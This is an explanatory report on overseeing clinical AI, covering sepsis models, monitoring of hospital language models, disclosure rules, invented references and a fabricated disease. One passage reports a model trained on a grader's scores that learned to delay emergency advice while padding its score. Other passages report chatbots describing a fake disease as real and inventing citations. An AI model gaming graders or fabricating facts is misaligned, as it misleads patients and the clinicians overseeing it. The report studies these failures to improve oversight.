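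Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, about as good as Epic's own 0.83 to 0.86. But the alert threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases still differed between hospitals. It was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so Michigan would have missed more cases if it had used Emory's threshold. All four systems had tuned the model to their own past patients, so the study can't show how it performs without tuning. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

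### Tracking capabilities instead of applications

Hospitals can monitor a sepsis model by regularly comparing its predictions with what happened to patients. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2026) argues that monitoring each application separately in this way doesn't suit language models.

A sepsis model learns from a particular group of patients, so staff can expect it to get worse as their own patients come to differ from that group. Nobody trained the language model for the hospital's task, and the hospital rarely knows what was in the training text. Its performance may change when someone rewrites the instructions, medical knowledge advances or the vendor updates the model without notice.

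The other reason is that a single model may draft notes, summarise hospital stays, answer patients' messages and suggest billing codes. Monitoring each application separately takes a lot of work, and each may produce too few errors to reveal a pattern. Kellogg and colleagues would instead group applications by the capabilities they share:

| Family | Capabilities | Examples of use |
|---|---|---|
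| Transforming content | Summarising, extracting information, classifying, simplifying, translating | Discharge summaries, medical coding, sorting patients' messages |
| Clinical knowledge | Clinical reasoning, finding documents | Decision support, literature searches |
| Control | Checking facts and standards, refusing unsafe requests, monitoring tone | Checking another model's output |

One paper describes a hospital that uses the same model to summarise hospital stays, draft visit notes and write discharge instructions. Each application occasionally omits information, but too rarely to cause concern on its own. When staff pool the error reports from all three, they find that the omissions occur when the input exceeds a certain length. Shortening the input fixes the problem in all three.

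Pooling results across applications makes a rise in errors easier to detect. Suppose, for example, that clinicians check 300 outputs from each of three applications and normally find serious errors in 1%, or three per application. This month they find six in each. Chance alone would produce six or more in a given application about 8% of the time, so six errors in one application would not be alarming. But the pooled total is 18 errors in 900 outputs, where nine is normal, and chance alone would produce 18 or more only about 0.5% of the time.

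Pooling can also hide a problem. If the error rate doubles for discharge instructions alone, the pooled rate rises only from 1% to 1.3%. Hospitals should therefore keep the separate counts too, especially since a missing fact may be harmless in a note for a doctor but dangerous in instructions for a patient. Kellogg and colleagues accept that one fix may not work for every application, and that very high-risk uses, such as treatment recommendations without human review, need their own monitoring. They haven't tested the scheme in a hospital. Their list of capabilities is provisional, and grew from eight entries in the 2025 preprint to ten in the published version.

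### Who would do it, and what would trigger action

Kellogg and colleagues want a central team to run the monitoring, with displays that show each department its own results. Someone must be accountable for finding the cause of a decline and restoring performance, and the hospital must decide in advance whom to tell if it takes a model offline. The team also needs to know about every application, including those that staff have built for themselves with a few lines of instructions. Kellogg and colleagues suggest rewarding people who report these.

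Automated measures would cover most of the output. If clinicians start editing drafts more heavily, the drafts may be getting worse, and a sudden change in response time may indicate an unannounced update. Another language model would grade the text, and people would review the cases it flags. The team might fix a problem by clarifying an instruction, correcting the document library or training users better, and it should check related models when it finds a fault in one.

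However, the proposal leaves it to future work to decide what error rate should trigger any of this. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) are somewhat more specific in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*. They want a review whenever a monitoring statistic crosses a preset threshold, a known failure returns or someone reports serious harm.

### How many notes clinicians would have to read

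Setting such a threshold means deciding how many outputs to check. Suppose a tool that drafts visit notes makes a serious error in 1% of them, and an update doubles the rate to 2%. Each month clinicians read a random sample and raise an alarm if they find a certain number of serious errors. The hours in this table assume that checking a note against the consultation takes six minutes:

| Notes read per month | Errors that raise an alarm | Chance of a false alarm in a normal month | Chance of noticing the doubled rate in a given month | Clinician hours per month |
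|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 2% | 14% | 10 |
| 300 | 7 | 3% | 39% | 30 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 5% | 85% | 100 |
| 1,500 | 25 | 1% | 85% | 150 |

So the hospital's reviewers would need to read about 1,000 notes a month, which takes more than half of one clinician's working time. Doing the same for nine applications would take 900 hours a month, the working time of between five and six full-time clinicians. If reviewers caught only 60% of the serious errors, they would have to read nearly 1,700 notes to find as many as they would in 1,000 if they caught every one.

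A smaller sample can work if the hospital accumulates evidence from month to month. Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest cumulative-sum (CUSUM) charts, which researchers have also used to monitor surgeons' results. To detect a rise in the serious error rate from 1% to 2%, each note with a serious error adds 0.69 to a running score (the logarithm of 2%/1%), and each note without one subtracts 0.01 (the logarithm of 99%/98%). The score never drops below zero. If the alarm is set at 3, a doubled error rate would take roughly 600 notes to trigger it, and false alarms would be several thousand notes apart.

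At 100 reviewed notes a month, that takes about six months. If the tool writes 10,000 notes a month, the update would cause about 600 additional serious errors in that time. A slow check may be acceptable for drafts that a physician corrects and signs, but not for messages that go straight to patients.

### When monitoring changes the care it measures

Using a second language model as the grader saves most of these hours, but it can also change the care it measures. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of a drafted note that leaves out an instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. The grader's criteria don't mention follow-up instructions, so the note passes. The team then tries several prompts for the drafting tool and keeps the one whose notes score highest. Since the scores don't penalise the omission, later notes may leave out the instruction more often while the reported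 quality goes up.

Adding the missing criterion may not be enough. In one study, eight types of grader were barely better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed, though they detected added or altered facts well. In another, researchers trained a model on a grader's scores, and it learned to delay the decisive advice, such as calling emergency services, and make up the lost points with extra suggestions. Judged by physicians' criteria that were not used in the training, its answers were less appropriate than the model's answers before that training. Neither study measured harm to patients.

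Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore want independent evidence for any change made because of a grader's scores. Assessors would compare the old and new versions on cases not used in development, without knowing which version wrote each output or how the grader scored it. Clinicians would also read a random sample of the outputs that passed, because reviewing only the flagged ones would miss the note without the chest-pain instruction.

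The grader can change too. In an audit of three commercial note-drafting tools, rewording the grader's instructions raised the share of suspected errors that the grader confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A hospital could mistake such a change for a sudden decline in the quality of its notes. Regrading a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already judged would reveal the change. The hospital would still need fresh cases to check whether the grader is accurate for its current patients.

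Older models have a similar problem. In the study by Wong and colleagues, a patient counted as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both, which makes the alert look correct. The share of patients with sepsis didn't change noticeably after the new version arrived, so this effect was probably small.

### What hospitals do now

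Many hospitals say they monitor their models, but the best surveys cover predictive AI, such as sepsis scores. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that among hospitals using predictive AI in 2024, 82% evaluated accuracy, 74% checked for bias and 79% monitored models after launch, though only 58% monitored all or most of them. An earlier study, reported by Healthcare Dive, found lower figures for tests on the hospital's own data, with 61% for accuracy and 44% for bias. A hospital can truthfully answer yes after checking 20 cases, so these surveys don't show whether the monitoring would detect a doubled error rate. In the 2024 survey, 74% of hospitals named more than one group as accountable for evaluation.

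The main US guidance is *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, published in 2025 by the Joint Commission, a non-profit organisation that accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI). It tells hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool and whether they will validate it on a sample that resembles local patients. After launch, hospitals should check a tool more often the closer it is to decisions about care. The guidance gives no sample sizes or error rates.

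In 2026 CHAI added detailed playbooks, and in June the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification. The certification covers an organisation's governance, data management, monitoring and training, but not individual products, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. A certificate is therefore evidence that a hospital has a process for finding faults, not that its note-drafting tool is accurate. Any healthcare organisation may apply, even without Joint Commission accreditation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. In July Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey network, announced that it was the first to earn the certification. The American College of Radiology will run a separate programme for radiology, starting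 with ten pilot sites in 2027, according to Jeffries (2026) in *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*.

The guidance also asks hospitals to report AI-related safety events confidentially to an independent body that can share the lessons without naming the hospitals. One such channel opened in August, when the patient-safety organisation ECRI extended its problem-reporting network to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*; Pennic, 2026, *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*). Reports can reveal faults too rare for a hospital to find by sampling its notes. A hospital that reads 1,000 notes a month for a year would probably not see an error that occurs in one of every 20,000, but 50 hospitals might each report it once. Reports can't provide an error rate, though, because nobody knows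 how many errors went unnoticed.

### Hospitals that cannot afford it

One objection is that only large hospitals have the staff for this, and Kellogg and colleagues concede that the computing and personnel "may be prohibitive" for some institutions. A hospital that produces 600 notes a month also couldn't review 1,000 even if it read them all. Richwine and colleagues found that critical access hospitals, which are remote and have fewer than 25 beds, were no less likely than others to adopt generative AI once other characteristics were taken into account. Yet in the 2024 survey, small and independent hospitals were less likely to test their predictive models.

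In *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* (Olsen, 2026), Joint Commission leaders say they designed the certification to work for small rural clinics as well as major health systems. The guidance lets hospitals use their existing quality and safety teams and have the vendor monitor the model. Vendor monitoring is cheap for the hospital, but the company is then judging its own product, so the contract should at least let the hospital see the raw results and check a sample itself.

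Kellogg and colleagues propose a "lite" version for small organisations that covers basic safety guardrails and summarising, with simple sampling and manual review. They also want regulators, insurers and industry to support shared monitoring services, using a standard format for logging what each model does. Hospitals could pool their findings without exchanging patient data. If ten hospitals with the same tool each spent ten hours a month reading 100 notes, together they would have the 1,000 notes needed to notice a doubled error rate.

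This works for a fault that reaches all ten hospitals, such as a bad update. It could miss a fault that affects only one hospital because of that hospital's patients or record-keeping, just as Emory's sepsis threshold would have been wrong for Michigan. Each hospital would still need to test the tool on its own past cases before launch and after major changes. A shared service could supply the software and statistical expertise for that test, but local clinicians would have to judge the results.

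## Disclosure to hospitals, patients and readers of studies

A hospital can test a tool better if it knows how the vendor built it, for which patients and with what results. Since January 2025 a US federal rule, HTI-1, has required vendors of certified health record software to supply these facts about the AI that comes with it. In October 2026 the government finalised the repeal of that requirement, effective 28 December.

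### Which products HTI-1 covered

The rule comes from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of the US health department that certifies health record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in Medicare's programmes for sharing health data, so the main vendors seek it.

In a guide for developers, ONC (2024) applies the HTI-1 rule to software that learns relationships from training data and produces an output to support a decision, whatever the level of risk. This includes sepsis scores, programs that look for tumours in images, and programs that send patients' messages to the right member of staff. It also includes language models that draft visit notes, because they help clinicians decide what to document. HTI-1 therefore covered many tools that device law does not regulate. A body-mass calculator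 falls outside the rule because it does not learn from data.

The rule requires disclosure only for models that the record vendor supplies as part of its certified product. If a hospital builds a model itself or buys one from another company, nobody has to describe it, even if its output appears in the patient's record. The record software only has to provide fields where the hospital can enter what it knows about the model.

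For each covered model, the vendor must describe 31 "source attributes" in plain language. Together, these descriptions are usually called a model card, which DHInsights (2026) likens to a nutrition label. The vendor must also analyse and reduce the model's risks, control how it uses data, and publish a summary of this work.

### What a completed entry tells a hospital

ONC sorts the 31 facts into nine groups. An entry for an imaginary sepsis score could look like this:

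| Group | What the vendor enters |
|---|---|
| Details and output | Vendor's name and contact address; developed with the vendor's own money; predicts the risk of sepsis as a score from 0 to 100 |
| Purpose | For nurses and doctors treating adults on general wards; informs their judgement and does not replace it |
| Cautions | Do not use for children or in intensive care; may raise an alert after treatment has begun |
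| Development | Trained on 400,000 stays at three city hospitals; uses age and sex but not race; few patients from rural areas |
| Fairness process | Vendor compared missed cases by sex, race and age, and adjusted the model for patients over 80 |
| External validation | Not available |
| Performance | AUC of 0.82 at the three training hospitals, 0.79 for patients over 80; results elsewhere and effect on deaths not available |
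| Maintenance | Vendor checks accuracy and fairness every three months; results at this hospital not available |
| Updates | Yearly, with faults corrected within 90 days |

This entry would satisfy the rule, although the vendor has never tested the score outside the hospitals that supplied its training data. ONC lets vendors mark 11 of the 31 facts as unavailable, including everything about outside testing. The rule sets no minimum performance, and vendors attest to their own compliance because there is no test procedure.

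Even so, a hospital committee could act on the entry. A rural hospital would see that its patients differ from those in the training data and that nobody has tested the score on patients like them. It could then test the score on its own past cases before showing it to staff.

The card could still fail to reveal a fault like the use of billing codes to define sepsis in Epic's first model, because none of the 31 attributes explicitly covers how the developer defined the outcome. A vendor could fill in every field and give a hospital the same misleading AUC.

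The attributes fit language models less well. ONC argued that developers can easily assess their accuracy because the training text already contains the correct next word. But a model can predict text well and still omit an allergy from a visit note. ONC said only that further evaluation for a specific use "may also be beneficial". It also let developers of models that use only free text state that their training data did not include variables such as race and language, although clinical notes often mention both.

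### The repeal

In December 2025, ONC proposed to stop requiring model cards, less than a year after they became compulsory. Its fact sheet on the proposed rule (HTI-5), *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, describes a plan to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven. One revision would "fully remove" the model card requirements. The law firm Nelson Mullins (2025) called these requirements narrow, but also "some of the only existing federal transparency guardrails for healthcare AI".

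Another law firm, Reed Smith, reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the final rule, ONC later said that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. A large majority of commenters on the proposal opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the cards' main readers were the hospital staff who buy tools and oversee their safety.

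ONC scaled back much of the rest of the proposal. The final rule removes 14 certification criteria instead of 34, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). It still removes the cards, as *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) confirms, and the essay adds that it also removes the duty to manage risks. Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review that the Government Accountability Office sent to Congress in November. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record vendors, welcomed the final rule without mentioning the cards.

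ONC is probably right that clinicians on a ward don't read the cards, even though its *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) told them to say "show me the source attributes!" to their managers and vendors. But the cards help hospitals decide what to buy, so bedside use is a poor measure of their value. One pharmacist on a purchasing committee who reads a card and objects can protect thousands of patients. The critics would have a stronger case if they also showed how often a card had changed a purchase or led to a local test.

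The estimated $1.55 billion in savings doesn't settle the matter either, because it covers the whole rule, including many criteria unrelated to AI.

The argument that other agencies are responsible is weaker. Much decision-support software is exempt from FDA device rules. The FDA recommends a plain-language description for exempt tools, which overlaps with the cards, but that recommendation covers software that advises clinicians on care, not tools that draft notes. The nondiscrimination rule forbids hospitals from using tools in a discriminatory way, but ONC itself had said that the cards would help hospitals comply.

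### Asking for the same facts in a contract

Hospitals can still demand the information when they buy. The Nonalgorithmic essay suggests writing the 31 attributes into the purchase agreement and requiring new answers with every model update. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026) provides sample contract clauses, a pre-purchase checklist, and a tiered approach for small hospitals and those that serve many poor patients.

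A hospital can use a contract to get more disclosure than HTI-1 required. The contract can cover a model from any company, require the developer to explain how it defined sepsis, and rule out "not available" as an answer about outside testing. A large hospital network will probably get most of what it asks for. A rural hospital with 20 beds has little power to insist, whereas the federal rule entitled it to the same card as everyone else.

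Separate contracts can also make more work for vendors. If 300 hospitals each send their own questionnaire and a vendor needs five hours to answer each one, it spends 1,500 hours on work that one standard card would mostly have covered. Hospitals could avoid this by agreeing on a common form, and the 31 attributes are an obvious starting point because vendors have already filled them in for existing products. Without such an agreement, hospitals will probably lose this information first for new models and major updates, where they need it most.

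The cards do not require vendors to publish source code or training data, which vendors could reasonably want to protect as trade secrets. Vendors sometimes object to disclosure on those grounds, but a competitor would learn little from reading that a sepsis score had an AUC of 0.82 and that few rural patients were in the training data. HTI-1 also let each hospital restrict the cards to selected users, and only the summary of risk management had to be public.

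The objection to disclosing trade secrets is stronger when the secrets belong to the supplier of the underlying language model. The FDA's proposed confidential file would not reveal them to hospitals. But the vendor can still disclose how its finished product performed, which would help a hospital more than a description of the training text.

### Notices to patients

California's AB 3030, which took effect in January 2025, applies to health facilities and physicians' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. A letter or email must begin with a notice that AI generated it, and an online chat must display the notice throughout. The message must also explain how to contact a human. This requirement is more useful than the notice, because patients rarely choose which software their clinic uses, but they can check an instruction they doubt with a person.

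The law exempts messages about appointments and bills, and any message that a licensed provider has read and reviewed. So it doesn't apply to the most familiar use, in which a model drafts a reply and a doctor checks and sends it. The exemption gives clinics a good reason to have someone read each message. But patients can't tell how carefully a message was checked, and the trials with planted errors showed how much wrong advice doctors can miss.

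Texas, by contrast, requires disclosure even when a practitioner has reviewed the AI's work. Under SB 1188, which took effect in September 2025, practitioners who use AI for diagnosis must review the records it creates and tell patients they used it. Patients whose doctors have checked everything may have no reason to act on this information.

A second California law, AB 489, took effect in January 2026. It prohibits AI products and their advertising from using words or letters that imply a licensed human is giving the advice, such as "MD" after a chatbot's name. This protects people who never read notices, because the company has to change the product. The state's professional licensing boards can enforce the ban.

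Disclosing AI involvement changes how people judge medical advice. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed identical answers to over 2,000 people and varied only the stated author. When participants believed AI was involved, even alongside a physician, they rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic and were less willing to follow it. The effect was smaller in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 1,400 patients at Duke Health. Respondents slightly preferred AI-drafted replies to those written by humans, but were slightly less satisfied when told AI had written them.

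Both studies used hypothetical messages, so they can't show whether patients with real symptoms would ignore the advice, but they do point to a problem with general labels. A useful warning would make people more suspicious of bad advice than of good advice. Putting the same label on every message doesn't help them tell the two apart, and it does harm if it makes a patient ignore a correct instruction to go to hospital.

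Patients have a reasonable claim to know whether a person or a language model wrote the messages they receive, whatever the effect on their health. But a legislature that wants disclosure notices to improve safety should first test them by sending real messages with different notices and recording whether patients ask questions, follow sound advice and catch errors planted in harmless details, such as the date of a visit.

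### The disappearing disclaimer

Chatbots for the public now give medical disclaimers less often than they used to. In *A longitudinal analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) gave successive models 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images and searched the answers for disclaimers, such as a statement that the model cannot give medical advice. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 0.97% for 2025 models on the questions, and from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025 on the images.

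By 2025 most of the models tested displayed no disclaimer, which undermines any claim that users are safe because chatbots tell them to see a doctor. The decline in disclaimers doesn't prove that the answers became more dangerous, since the newer models may have been more accurate and a sentence that appears under every answer soon becomes easy to ignore. The study counted phrases and did not measure what users did after reading them.

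Restoring the old warning that the model is not a doctor would achieve little. In the Oxford trial, the participant with a stiff neck and a terrible headache needed GPT-4o to ask whether the pain had come on suddenly, and the warning would not have done that. Users can act on a specific instruction, such as to call an ambulance if the headache reached its worst within a minute.

### What a study must report

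Doctors and hospitals also learn about models from published studies, many of which leave out details that readers need to judge or repeat the work. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (Huo et al., 2025) reviewed 137 studies. All but one tested a closed commercial model without giving enough information to identify the version, and only 39% reported the date the questions were asked. None adequately described the model's characteristics, including settings such as temperature, which controls how much the answers vary.

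TRIPOD-LLM (Gallifant and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025) is a guideline for studies that develop, adapt or evaluate language models in health care. Which of its 19 main items apply depends on the type of study. Under the guideline, papers should report the model's name and version, the last date of its training, the prompts, and settings such as temperature and maximum length. If people graded the answers, the paper should also describe their qualifications, their instructions and how often they agreed.

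CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, has 12 items for studies of chatbots that give health advice. The items include when and where the researchers entered their questions, whether they started a new chat session for each question, and how they defined a good answer. Within a single session, a chatbot can use earlier messages, so the tenth answer may depend on the previous nine.

An imaginary study reports that "ChatGPT answered 84% of 50 questions about warfarin correctly." A reader can't tell which model it tested, who decided what was correct, or whether the result still applies. A fuller report would print the questions and instructions, give the exact model version, and state that the researchers asked each question once, in a new session, at a temperature of zero, between 3 and 5 March 2026. It would also say that two pharmacists, unaware of which system had written the answers,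 compared them with a named guideline and agreed on 46 of the 50 (kappa 0.70), and that a third settled the other four. It would give the result as 42 correct answers, or 84%, with a 95% interval of 71% to 92%.

The percentage is the same, but a hospital can now check whether it uses that version and put the same questions to its own model. Another researcher can check whether any of the eight wrong answers were dangerous. If the vendor has withdrawn the model, nobody can repeat the study exactly, so the researchers should also publish the model's answers.

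The review by Huo and colleagues covers studies that came out before the guidelines, so it measures the need for them and not whether they work. Journals could find out by checking a sample of papers from before and after they started to require a completed checklist. An editor who returns a paper without a version number has more influence than a guideline that authors may ignore. Complete reporting also can't rescue a badly designed study. Fifty easy questions remain easy when the authors describe them fully. (Whether authors used AI to write the paper is a separate disclosure.)

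### Public lists of hospital tools

Better studies also depend on knowing what hospitals use. In Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes that hospitals publish a list of all the AI products they use in clinical practice. Raji also wants hospitals to describe how staff work with each product, and vendors to share how they test. The interview cites a review in which only 5% of studies of medical language models used real patient data.

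A list of the products hospitals use would do little for patients, but a researcher could use it to find that many hospitals rely on a summarising tool that nobody has tested independently. If a vendor announced a faulty update, journalists and regulators could see which hospitals might be affected. To make this possible, each entry needs to include the version, the task, the date of introduction and whether a person checks the output before it takes effect.

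Publishing a list of its tools should take a hospital little extra work, because it already needs one internally to monitor them. Hospitals could leave out technical details that would help an attacker.

An inventory lists the AI a hospital uses but not how well it works. A Medicare pilot called WISeR shows the value of publishing results too. In six states, companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should approve certain treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the rate rose to 84% after human review. Reviewers therefore approved about 58% of the requests the AI had not. The public knows about the pilot's problems partly because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for records. The records showed that Medicare had sent compliance demands to four of the six companies in the first three months,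 over problems including late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials.

The essay argues that model cards exist to reveal facts such as the companies' financial interest in denials, since part of their pay comes from the savings. HTI-1 would probably not have revealed this interest, because it requires disclosure of who funded a tool's development, not of how the vendor earns money from the tool's decisions. A hospital or agency should ask for the payment terms separately to avoid a contract that rewards denials.

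Disclosure is most useful when the buyer and vendor have agreed what will happen if the facts are unfavorable. The "Validity Case" proposed by Mukundan and colleagues lists possible consequences, including narrowing the permitted use, gathering more evidence, withdrawing the claim and reconsidering decisions already made. For the imaginary sepsis score, the contract could require a test on the hospital's own past patients within 60 days. If the AUC fell below 0.75, the vendor would have to adjust the score and test it again before staff saw any alerts, or the hospital could cancel without penalty.

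## The invented skin disease and false references in papers

A statement in a paper that its content is made up helps only people who read the paper. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team posted two papers about a skin disease that does not exist, and said in the text that the work was made up. Chatbots still described the disease as real, and a peer-reviewed journal published an article that cited the work.

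### How bixonimania became a diagnosis

In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says she teaches students how language models work and wanted an example they could follow from the first mention of a disease to a chatbot's answer. The team invented "bixonimania", which supposedly causes sore eyes and pink eyelids after too much screen time. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the team published two blog posts and put the two papers on a preprint server, where researchers post work that has not been peer reviewed.

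The papers contained many clues that they were fake. The lead author's name translates roughly as "the lying loser", and his university and its city are imaginary. The methods section states that the 50 patients are invented. The acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise for the use of their laboratory, and the papers credit the Sideshow Bob Foundation with part of the funding.

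In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit it. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease, which is an easy way to mislead a chatbot, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, then suggested bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens. Neither account gives the number of questions asked, so we can't calculate an error rate from the experiment.

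She attributes the result mainly to training data, since many models learn from a huge public archive of web pages. But a few months is a short time for new pages to get into a finished model, so chatbots with web access may have found them by searching. Because the word was invented, every page about it was part of the hoax, and nothing in the search results would have contradicted it. A company can block a bad page from its search tool at once, but removing something a model has learned is much harder.

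The journal article then described bixonimania as an emerging condition of the skin around the eyes. Osmanovic Thunström says this made chatbots treat the disease as better established, though this is her observation, not a measured effect. Chatbots had already passed the error from a preprint to people asking about their eyes, and it had separately entered a journal that chatbots could cite. People who asked about sore eyelids were given a cause and a diagnosis, but not the preprint's clues that the disease was invented, such as its mention of the Starship Enterprise.

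The preprint server has since taken down both papers. Tangermann reports in *Top Medical Journal Publishes Searing Article Warning Against Medical AI* that journals also retracted work that cited them. Asking today's chatbots about bixonimania would be a poor retest because many articles online now expose the hoax. A safer and more informative test would be to put a new fake paper in a private document library and check whether the model detects what is wrong with it.

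### Counting references to papers that don't exist

The bixonimania preprints existed, but a language model asked for sources can also invent papers, combining a plausible title with the names of real researchers and a real journal. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that models still do this even when they can search the web.

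The largest audit of references in medical papers appeared in *The Lancet* in May 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University checked 97.1 million references in 2.5 million open-access papers. Their software looked up each reference's identifier and compared the record with the title given in the paper. If the two didn't match, it searched four databases for the title. They counted the reference as an ordinary mistake if the title turned up under another identifier, and as fabricated if it didn't turn up at all.

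The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Most of the affected papers had only one or two, but in a 2025 paper on bladder surgery, 60% of the 30 references checked were invented and credited to real urologists. The audit can't show how often a language model was responsible, because paper mills, which sell fraudulent manuscripts, also invent references.

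Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references from three preprint archives and a sample of biomedical journals. They measured the share of titles that matched nothing in the databases and subtracted the same share from before ChatGPT, to exclude the usual misprints and obscure sources. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv (biology), 0.39% on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing) and 1.91% on SSRN (social science and law). Across the four collections, they estimate almost 147,000 invented references in 2025.

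The two studies give very different rates of false references in biomedical journals. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 0.27% of references are false. The *Lancet* audit found false references in one paper in 277, which works out at about 0.013% of references, a twentieth as high, given roughly 39 checked references per paper and 1.4 false ones per affected paper. The audit skipped references without an identifier, which probably include many invented ones, and Practical Neurology points out that it never estimated how many fabrications it missed. Zhao and colleagues' method could overestimate the rate if authors began citing more real work that the databases don't cover. The true rate probably lies between the two figures, and both studies found a steep rise.

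False references also appear in papers at computing conferences. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) found that about one in twenty 2025 papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and at USENIX Security had at least two likely false references. They counted a reference as false only if the work did not exist or the list of authors was substantially wrong. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with false references at three language-technology conferences over two years, half of them at the most recent meeting.

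Peer review catches few invented references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

### An audit that was wrong by a factor of 100

Audits can also produce false alarms. In January 2026 a preprint reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced. Its author withdrew the figure in November. İlter (2026) explains in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* that the audit software read the references from PDF files, where missing spaces joined identifiers to the words after them and made them look invented. It also failed to read any references from 16 of the papers.

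For the second audit, İlter took the references from the authors' source files, did not count a failed search as evidence that a work was missing, and reviewed the doubtful cases by hand. This left 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14% (95% interval 0.08% to 0.25%). Nine of the 13 were in papers that the first audit had failed to read.

Nine references also mixed real and invented details. For example, one gave the correct archive number for a well-known paper but the wrong authors and an altered title. A program that only checks whether the number works would accept it.

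### Real sources that don't support the claim

A genuine reference may not support the sentence it follows. This error is harder to detect than an invented reference, and people made it long before language models. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, cite a 2015 systematic review of medical journals in which 25.4% of the citations checked misrepresented their source to some degree, and 11.9% did so seriously. Rates in individual studies ranged from under 7% to over 80%.

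One of their examples concerns a survey of how many focus groups researchers use. The survey recommended no particular number. The survey team later checked 205 articles that cited it and found that about half had presented its description of common practice as advice.

People do miscite papers too, and they do it far more often than references are invented, so a journal that screens only for invented references will miss most bad citations. But human miscitation doesn't excuse invented references, which were rare before these tools became popular. A reader can open a misquoted paper and see the mistake, whereas an invented reference wastes the time of everyone who looks for it. The rate of human miscitation also doesn't show whether authors who use a model misquote real sources more or less often than they did before.

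### Summaries that claim more than the study

Models can also misstate a paper that they have in front of them. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion:

- dropping the limits on whom a finding covers, so that "patients in this trial" becomes "patients"
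- changing the past tense to the present
- turning a finding into a recommendation

In one trial, the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary of the trial described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option". The summary omits the comparison with a placebo and the 26-week period, and adds a general claim about safety.

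Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The table shows how many of the summaries did, with a plain request and with one that told the model not to introduce inaccuracies:

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made three of these four models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee can't explain why, but their finding is a reason not to rely on untested instructions. A lower temperature setting reduced the problem.

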